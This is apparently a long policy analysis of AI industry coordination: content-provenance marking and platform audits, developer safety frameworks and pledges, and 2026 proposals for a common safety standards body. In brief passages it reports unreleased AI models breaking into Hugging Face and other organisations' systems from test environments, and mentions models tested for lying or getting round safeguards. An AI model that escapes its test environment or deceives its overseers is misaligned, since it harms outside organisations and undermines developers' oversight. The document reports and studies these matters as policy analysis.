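Platforms then have to keep the marks. In October 2025 reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight social media platforms. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was "altered or synthetic", in a description they had to click to open. Google, which owns YouTube, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, both sit on the C2PA's steering committee.

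Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test that autumn. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. In a second audit, shortly before marking laws took effect in 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 new items. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved, and Meta still did not seem to be adding credentials to images from its own generator.

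Few of the images people want to check have credentials. Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026) reports on 31,734 checks people made with a Japanese company's image checker. Only 5.8% of the images carried C2PA data, and 87.3% had no record of AI generation, a camera or editing. People presumably submit images they already find suspicious, so the share among all images online could be quite different.

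Chatbots are a poor substitute for provenance marks. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots tested by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even their own.

### Who pays and who gains

A company that marks its images pays for the work and may lose customers who don't want to reveal how they made a picture. When The Washington Post ran its test, OpenAI let customers on its "pro" plan download some Sora videos without the visible logo, which suggests that some people will pay for unmarked output. Most of the benefit goes to people who see the image later, who are seldom the company's customers. Platforms are in a similar position because they have to rebuild the systems that process uploads, and a label may make a post or advertisement less appealing.

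Part of the difficulty is coordination. Platforms gain little by reading credentials if few generators add them, and generators gain little by adding them if platforms discard them. But in Indicator's first audit, Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, even though each controlled both the generator and the platform and so didn't have to rely on another company.

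If public trust in images is worth more to these companies than the cost of marking them, they are in a social dilemma, because each can benefit from that trust while leaving the marking to others. If it is worth less, they are more like the website owners who did not care about their visitors' privacy. The audits can't distinguish between these explanations.

No gatekeeper has pushed provenance the way browser makers pushed HTTPS. A warning on every image without a credential would appear on most genuine photographs, and people would soon ignore it. The platforms could act as gatekeepers by demanding credentials from the generators, but they too have been slow to adopt the standard.

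Google, Microsoft and OpenAI adopted MCP within months, which shows that they can cooperate on a rival's standard when it improves their products. They have been slower to adopt content provenance, probably in large part because they gain less from it themselves.

This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because provenance is also the harder task. MCP works as soon as one application and one server support it, but a provenance mark may have to pass through a generator, an editor and a platform. If each handles it correctly 80% of the time, only about half the marks reach the viewer. Some people also try to remove the marks, and others use generators that never add them.

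The two standards also look further apart because people measure them differently. MCP's downloads measure volume, while the provenance audits test whether a mark reaches the person it is meant for. If both were judged by volume, provenance would look very successful beside MCP, since Google counts 180 billion watermarked items. The Agentic AI Foundation acknowledges that its usage figures do not show where MCP requests fail.

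### Laws that require marking

Since August 2026, California and the European Union have required many AI companies to mark what their systems produce.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who must add marks | providers of generators with more than a million monthly users | providers of generative AI systems |
| What they must mark | images, video and audio | images, video, audio and text |
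| In force since | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |

California's law was due to apply from January 2026, but the legislature delayed it. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), providers must put a hidden mark in each file, let users add a visible one, and offer the public a free detection tool. From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's amending bill will also require large platforms to detect provenance data. The amended law also covers makers of cameras and recorders and websites that offer AI models for download, according to National Law Review.

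Article 50 of the EU's AI Act imposes the duty on providers. A June 2026 amendment gave systems already on the market a four-month extension, according to Ropes & Gray, another law firm. The Act also requires professional users to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest, according to Cobalt, a third law firm. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

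These laws have already changed what developers do. In October 2026 OpenAI said it would watermark text and code generated in the EU (Bonk, 2026, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*). A text watermark usually biases the model's choices between equally suitable words in a secret pattern, which a detector can find in a long enough passage. OpenAI limited the change to the EU and gave the EU's marking law as its reason, so the law very probably caused it. A software company can comply in one region more cheaply than a phone maker can, so a European marking law may do less for people elsewhere than the charger law did.

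Compliance further along the chain looks weak so far. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study of Facebook and Instagram advertisements published in October, when labelling rules in New York and the EU already applied to advertising. The study comes from Resemble AI, which sells detection software, and some of the files it flagged may not have been made with AI. Even with a high error rate, though, there would still be many undisclosed AI advertisements.

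The extension for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. That day Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had written a text. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, told Byrne he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective way to detect the marks.

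## AI developers' safety frameworks and pledges since 2023

An AI developer that follows a strict safety framework may have to hold back a finished model because it might help someone make a weapon, which is a much greater burden than marking an image. Developers began publishing these frameworks in 2023, before any law required them to, and twelve companies had one by the end of 2025. The leading developers have since revised theirs, and the current versions let them consider how careful their rivals are.

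### How the frameworks spread

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-made content, report publicly on what their models could do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change. They intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues.

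*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a change in scope between the July and September 2023 rounds of commitments. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market so, read literally, a company that stayed just behind the leader had committed to nothing. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own most powerful existing model.

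In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The idea came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has issued three more versions since. Also in May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and four others joined later.

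METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published framework as of December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. By that count, at least eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published the framework they had promised.

No Chinese developer was on METR's list. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that three leading Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had still not published a framework by mid-2026. It also urged Mistral, the leading European developer, to publish a full framework. Companies without a framework may still do safety work, as Alibaba Cloud does through safety teams for its models and its wider systems. The index's reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings reflected Chinese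 regulation more than the companies' own initiative.

The number of frameworks grew from three to twelve in the nineteen months after the Seoul summit. A company gains no compatibility by publishing one, so network effects explain little of this growth. The summit probably helped by making it embarrassing to have nothing to show, but in the same months California and the European Union were preparing laws that would require published frameworks. It is impossible to tell from the timing how much each contributed.

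### What a framework contains

A framework begins with a list of dangers. METR found that the most common were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could make AI advance faster than a developer can keep it safe. The lists otherwise differ. Google includes large-scale manipulation, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now handles it through its usage rules. Cohere concentrates on more ordinary harms, such as malware and illegal discrimination.

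For each danger, the developer usually sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out two. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it could open new ones. In biology, a High model could help a novice create a known threat, and a Critical model could help an expert develop a new one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

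The developer then tests its models against the thresholds. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company runs "early warning evaluations" before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It sets an alert level below each critical threshold so that a model should trigger the alert before it becomes dangerous. Testers try to give the model the tools and computing time that a determined user would, since inadequate testing can make a model look harmless. Google tests a later version only if it judges that the version's added capabilities are enough to undermine the earlier safety case.

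Safeguards either limit what users can do with a model or protect its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The first kind includes classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Weights need protection because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

The final decision stays inside the company. At OpenAI, an advisory group of safety staff makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear who at Google could stop a release against senior executives' wishes. The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also found the company's new governance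 section thin.

METR's comparison shows which promises are common and which are rare.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| safeguards on release | 12 |
| some form of oversight | 12 |
| a procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| security for model weights | 11 |
| capability thresholds | 9 |
| a schedule for testing | 9 |
| conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| conditions for halting development | 8 |
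| tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

Promises that could delay a model are among the rarer ones, as expected if delay is a social dilemma. But eleven companies promised security, which can be very expensive, so the pattern is only approximate. The count also gives vague and firm promises equal weight.

### Whether companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic check of the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four indicators, one of which was whether the company took steps to protect children. They then searched for evidence in what each of the 16 signatories had itself published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A company got a point for an indicator if this evidence showed that it had done what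 the indicator described.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The six highest-scoring companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers. Early signatories generally did better than late ones, which may be because they had more time or because the companies that cared most about safety signed first. Scores were lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies got zero.

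These scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ a good deal from what they do. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company that guards its weights well has a reason not to describe how, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. A company that scored zero may therefore have kept its promise, and one that scored high might have done the same things without promising.

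The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, also grades companies on quality. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June, including test results, safety incidents and answers to a survey that five of the nine companies completed. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

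| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The index comes closer to measuring conduct than Wang and colleagues' study does, but it depends more on opinion. The institute keeps the individual experts' grades secret, so outsiders can't see how much the experts agreed. The index also counts a company's response to the institute's own survey as one of its indicators. Still, both studies found large differences between companies and put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google near the top.

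Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several incidents that show how companies behave when a rule becomes inconvenient. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, recorded them. In August 2025, xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

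In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model that it had classed as High capability in cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's safety framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that the company had not met this requirement. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. By its own account, it had no robust way to measure that ability.

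The same month, Google released an upgrade to its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google cited its existing safety evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro and later said it had run more. A week after the upgrade, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project took this as a sign that the upgrade had already been running on a new model.

Gallagher chose these examples to support an argument for stricter rules, so they don't show how often such things happen. In all three, though, the company that wanted to release the model also decided what its own rule meant. The chemical makers in Responsible Care also assessed themselves, but their association could in principle expel them.

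### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all mention competitors in their frameworks, which a developer concerned only with the risks of its own models would have little reason to do.

OpenAI added its clause in its April 2025 revision. It wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this clause in particular.

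Google's safety framework lets the company consider rivals' models when deciding whether a remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google can also treat its security as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google says some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all the relevant developers adopt them.

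This reasoning makes sense for a single release, because stricter safeguards on one model protect few people if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, even though each could correctly say that its own release added little to the danger. Similarly, in Van Huyck and colleagues' effort experiments, a single low choice reduced everyone's pay.

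Anthropic's clauses instead mostly commit it to be more careful in certain circumstances. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
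- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The first promise binds Anthropic when waiting would hurt it least, and may lapse once a competitor catches up. In the second, Anthropic offers to be careful if everyone else is, as a company in a coordination problem would. However, that condition is hard to meet. If five competitors each had an independent 90% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five had them would be only 59%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each competitor, and it alone judges whether the evidence is strong enough.

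### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's first policy consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards, and it would not train or release the model without them. These commitments did not depend on what other developers did, though Anthropic could revise the policy and had noted that it might do so if others did not make similar commitments.

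This worked fairly well for the first demanding level. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the safeguards meant to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons. It reported that it could do this alone and at reasonable cost, and that the policy had pushed it to build better classifiers. In the same month, however, it narrowed the matching security standard, which no longer had to protect the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers at that level came mainly from ordinary users getting around its safeguards, not from employees stealing the model.

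Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment to stop if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place. The policy has included an appendix on competitors since that version. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes about the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

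In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, so the company often could not tell whether a model had passed one. Governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, especially in Washington. And a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable national spy agencies was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

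The policy describes the difficulty as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to influence the others. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's stated fear of pausing alone doesn't show whether developers face a coordination problem or a social dilemma, because a firm that adopts a standard alone does badly in both.

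Other evidence points towards a social dilemma, at least for delay. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But a slowdown would have been very costly commercially, and Anthropic would have lost customers to its rivals. A rival could gain customers in the same way if it quietly broke a joint agreement to pause while Anthropic kept to it.

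Anthropic added one check on arguments about competitors. If it bases a decision heavily on the claim that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve that decision. Anthropic must also publish its comparison with those rivals and explain what it has done to press for regulation.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing competitors. Anthropic had hoped to start a "race to the top", and it credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google to adopt similar ones within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, raised the concern that companies may also copy the new version's retreats from earlier commitments.

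### Which parts are coordination problems

A framework bundles together several practices, and developers have different reasons to hesitate over each.

| Part of a framework | What a developer gains from it | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| shared test methods and incident formats | results and warnings it can compare with others' | coordination problem |
| publishing the framework | a better reputation, at little cost | neither problem |
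| classifiers that block misuse | fewer scandals involving its own model | neither while they are cheap, social dilemma if they drive customers away |
| security for model weights | protection of its own property | neither at ordinary levels, social dilemma at the highest |
| delaying a dangerous model | little, if rivals take its customers | social dilemma |

Shared test methods are the closest AI equivalent to the plug and railway gauge standards in earlier cases. Developers currently measure danger against different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools. Google, in the version of its framework that METR examined, compared it with a world without generative AI. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A regulator therefore cannot easily tell whether two companies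 that report "below the threshold" mean the same thing. Each developer would find its results more useful if others used the same baseline, and switching would take little effort.

Even here, a company may hold out for a test that suits its own models, as firms do in Farrell and Simcoe's analysis of rival standards. Agreeing on a format for incident reports is also a coordination problem, but getting developers to file the reports is a free-rider problem, because each developer benefits from reading about its rivals' failures whether or not it admits its own.

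A developer's model weights are very valuable to it, so it will pay for some security out of self-interest, which may be why almost every framework includes it. But the highest levels of security can cost a developer more than it gains from them, even when all developers would gain if everyone paid. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five developers can spend $100 million on stronger security. Each developer's spending saves it $30 million in expected losses and saves each of the other four $25 million, because a disaster involving one company's stolen model would bring public anger and new restrictions on all of them. If all five spend the money, each saves $130 million and comes out $30 million ahead. But whatever the others do, each is $70 million better off if it doesn't spend.

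If most of the harm fell on the public and little on the industry, developers might be worse off if they all paid for safety measures than if none did. In that case they would not be in a social dilemma with each other, and an agreement among them would not help.

Monitoring a model during training can also take substantial computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new system examines every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model processes, aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the computing power required. A rival without such monitoring could do about a fifth more training on the same machines.

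A developer will sometimes slow down alone. In August 2026, OpenAI suspended about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold, apparently without waiting for its rivals to do the same. An unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. But OpenAI had its own reasons to pause, since the break-in had embarrassed it directly and another could have been worse for it. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, likewise did more to prevent accidents at their own plants than to cut pollution. Two weeks is also a short delay, and gives little evidence about whether a company would wait for six months.

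A few large companies that deal with each other for years can sometimes escape a social dilemma, because each can stay careful as long as the others do. Anthropic's offer to match careful competitors depends on this. But the companies must be able to see who is being careful, and Wang and colleagues found the least public evidence about the security of model weights. Publishing more detail might help rivals check that security, but it might also help thieves steal the weights.

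Outside inspectors could check AI developers without making the details public, as INPO's teams do at nuclear plants. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin assessing the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. Anthropic has committed to a yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. It requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. In 2026, leading developers also called for the option of a joint slowdown, provided their competitors accept the same terms.

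### Flexibility and its critics

Developers defend frequent revisions as a way of learning. After a year under its first policy, Anthropic (2026) found that it had several times not met the letter of its requirements. One set of tests was three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, and tests in one area did not establish the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that the risk had been minimal and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

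The developers' best example of why tests need to change comes from biology. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that a model is safe. Passing them doesn't show that a model is dangerous either. Laboratory trials with real people would give better evidence, but by the time one is finished, developers have released stronger models. A company that had fixed its tests in 2023 would have been left with tests that no longer measured the danger. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it started rewriting its framework in August 2026, saying that most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

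Critics reply that companies revise their rules mainly when the rules are about to require a sacrifice. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the weaker pause pledges a "moving goalpost". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, since Anthropic abandoned commitments that others may have relied on. Gallagher cites two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for very large training runs want a return. GovAI took a middle position. It preferred a company that was honest about its limits to one that left in place promises it would not honour, but noted that the new reports still relied largely on the company's own account.

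Each side is right about a different revision. Anthropic would probably have wanted more time between assessments even if the same rules had bound all its competitors, because its complaint was about the quality of the tests. It dropped the pause commitment partly because of its competitors, and better tests would not have removed that reason.

Rules can also be flexible without the companies writing them. Gallagher accepts that legislators probably shouldn't set technical standards for AI, and points to American accounting, where an independent board of experts, supervised by a federal regulator, writes and revises the standards. Companies can argue for changes but can't make them themselves.

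## The attempts of 2026 at a common safety standard for AI developers

At the start of 2026, each leading AI developer tested its models by its own methods and judged the results itself. During the year the developers made several attempts at a common standard, some of them with the US government. Each attempt can be checked for four things: a deadline for compliance, a way to measure compliance, an inspector who can verify it, and a consequence for staying out. The southern railways needed little more than a deadline, because a line that kept the old gauge would have been cut off from its neighbours. An AI developer can gain by ignoring a safety standard that delays its models, so a deadline alone is not enough.

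### Improvised rules in Washington

At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in France in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set AI rules. According to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the coalition to cooperate on access to advanced models and trade in chips, and to exclude China.

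Within about five weeks, each of the three had also published his own plan. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that all three wanted outsiders to test the most capable models before release, and a single body to set standards and certify compliance. They disagreed about how much power Washington should have. According to SiliconANGLE, Amodei modeled his plan on the Federal Aviation Administration, the government agency that certifies aircraft designs.

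The US government was already intervening without a standard. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that officials worried about hacking had turned to "improvised regulation" twice by mid-July, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In August the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

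These interventions gave developers a reason to want a common test regardless of what their rivals did. A company cannot plan a release without knowing what will get its model blocked, and a published test could make that clear in advance. But only the government could promise not to block a model that passed, so a standard could provide this certainty only if officials accepted its results.

### Hassabis's proposal and the FINRA model

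On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the plan that developers took furthest. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers.

FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for its members, licenses the people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes. Its members' fees pay for this work, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its power comes from the law, which generally requires American brokers that deal with the public to belong to it, so expulsion can end a firm's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, approves most of its rules and hears appeals against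 its penalties. FINRA is therefore only partly a self-regulator, and its membership is much less voluntary than that of the nuclear industry's institute.

The body Hassabis proposed would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. Developers would share their frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every three months. Developers would help design them at first, but later the body would write its own secret tests so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

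Sharing models would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, regardless of where it was developed or whether its weights were public. Less capable models would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The compulsory stage matters because waiting for a review is probably a social dilemma. Suppose two developers each decide whether to wait a month for testing, using invented figures. A developer that waits loses $40 million in delayed sales, but its testing prevents accidents and scandals that would have cost each developer $60 million. If only one waits, it also loses $100 million of business to the other.

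| Gain to a developer that... | if its rival waits | if its rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| waits | $80 million | −$80 million |
| does not wait | $160 million | 0 |

Each developer is $80 million better off not waiting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both waited than if neither did. Waiting would become the better choice if skipping the review carried a penalty of more than $80 million, which the voluntary stage lacks. Losing the American market would cost a leading developer far more than that.

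Hassabis gave no date for moving from the first stage to the second. It would happen "once the assessment protocol is shown to be effective and robust", so a developer that disliked compulsory tests could keep arguing that the protocol wasn't robust yet. Similarly, the US Congress set no target date in 1975 when it told the country to use metric units more.

A review shortly before release would also come too late for some of the accidents that alarmed people in 2026. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments. An inspector would have to be present during development to catch such problems.

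*Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* (Peers) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, among others, praised the idea. Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on. The SEC would oversee the new body. The SEC already has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators (Fortune, 2026), but that authority concerns the securities business, so Congress would probably have had to extend it before the SEC could keep an AI model off the market.

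In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three former officials and policy researchers thought the FINRA form reasonable but saw problems in the details. Companies that pay their own examiners may get lenient ones, as happened with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA guards against this by giving public members a majority on its board. Unlike FINRA, whose inspections have never uncovered a military secret, a body that held every leading developer's unreleased models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. America's allies might not trust an American body funded by the industry. Developers currently give outsiders access one release at a time and on their own terms, so an independent inspector might see only what a company chose to show.

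Their main remedy was to have developers pay for shared testing equipment, but to have only neutral funders pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. This would make it harder for a company to buy an easy standard, though the people writing the standard would still depend on the developers for much of the expertise they need.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began to build a standards body themselves. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that they had been discussing one before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea.

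The companies first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. By 24 September, the companies had decided to go ahead without the government. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and were considering several well-known people as its chief executive.

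The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. All three are sensible places to start. Shared tests would make developers' results comparable, and certification would let customers and insurers identify trustworthy auditors.

Three companies that meet regularly should be able to agree on tests and formats. But the authority could not make members report their own incidents, or hold a model back until its test results are in, without a way to punish them. As of late September, its founders had not set out any enforcement powers. Without government backing, it also could not keep a model off the market or promise that officials would accept a model it had passed.

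The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the authority was planned to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In early December 2026, its founders had not yet missed that deadline.

### The hold-outs and the charge of a cartel

*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, advised President Trump against the body. Meta had good reason to be wary, because three of its main competitors would have chosen the tests, certified the auditors and perhaps decided when everyone should slow down. Even honest rivals tend to write tests that suit the models and methods they know. In Farrell and Simcoe's terms, the founders of a standard get an extra reward when their own version wins, and Meta would have had to adopt a version it had not helped to write.

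Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, objected to the reasoning behind the calls for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as calling predictions that AI could destroy humanity "irresponsible" and "not grounded on science". If Huang is right, developers that wait for tests give up sales and useful products for very little benefit. Nvidia would then resemble the American firms that expected no benefit from metric units even if everyone converted. Nvidia also sells chips to developers, so it would lose sales in a slowdown even if the slowdown were wise.

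Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere has published its own safety framework, and according to The Straits Times, Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but questioned who would write the rules, which companies would have a say in them, and whom they would benefit.

The worry arises because a fixed review cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If a full review cost every developer $10 million per model, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year and 5% for one that takes in $200 million. Hassabis's exemption for less capable models would protect most small companies, but a company about to catch up with the leaders would have to pay the full cost. Hassabis also expected the title of "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, which might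 draw customers away from companies without it.

Gomez's complaint has two partial answers. Small developers may benefit from a shared test, because they can't afford to design a good one themselves and customers are less likely to take their word. The people a dangerous model might harm also have an interest in the outcome, whichever companies win. Neither point justifies letting three companies write the rules alone. A board with independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, as Hassabis had proposed, would address more of Gomez's complaint.

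The word "cartel" also raises a legal question, because American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society had argued that cut-price engineering would endanger the public, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement among AI developers to delay their models would face a similar objection, because the companies would be jointly restricting what they sell.

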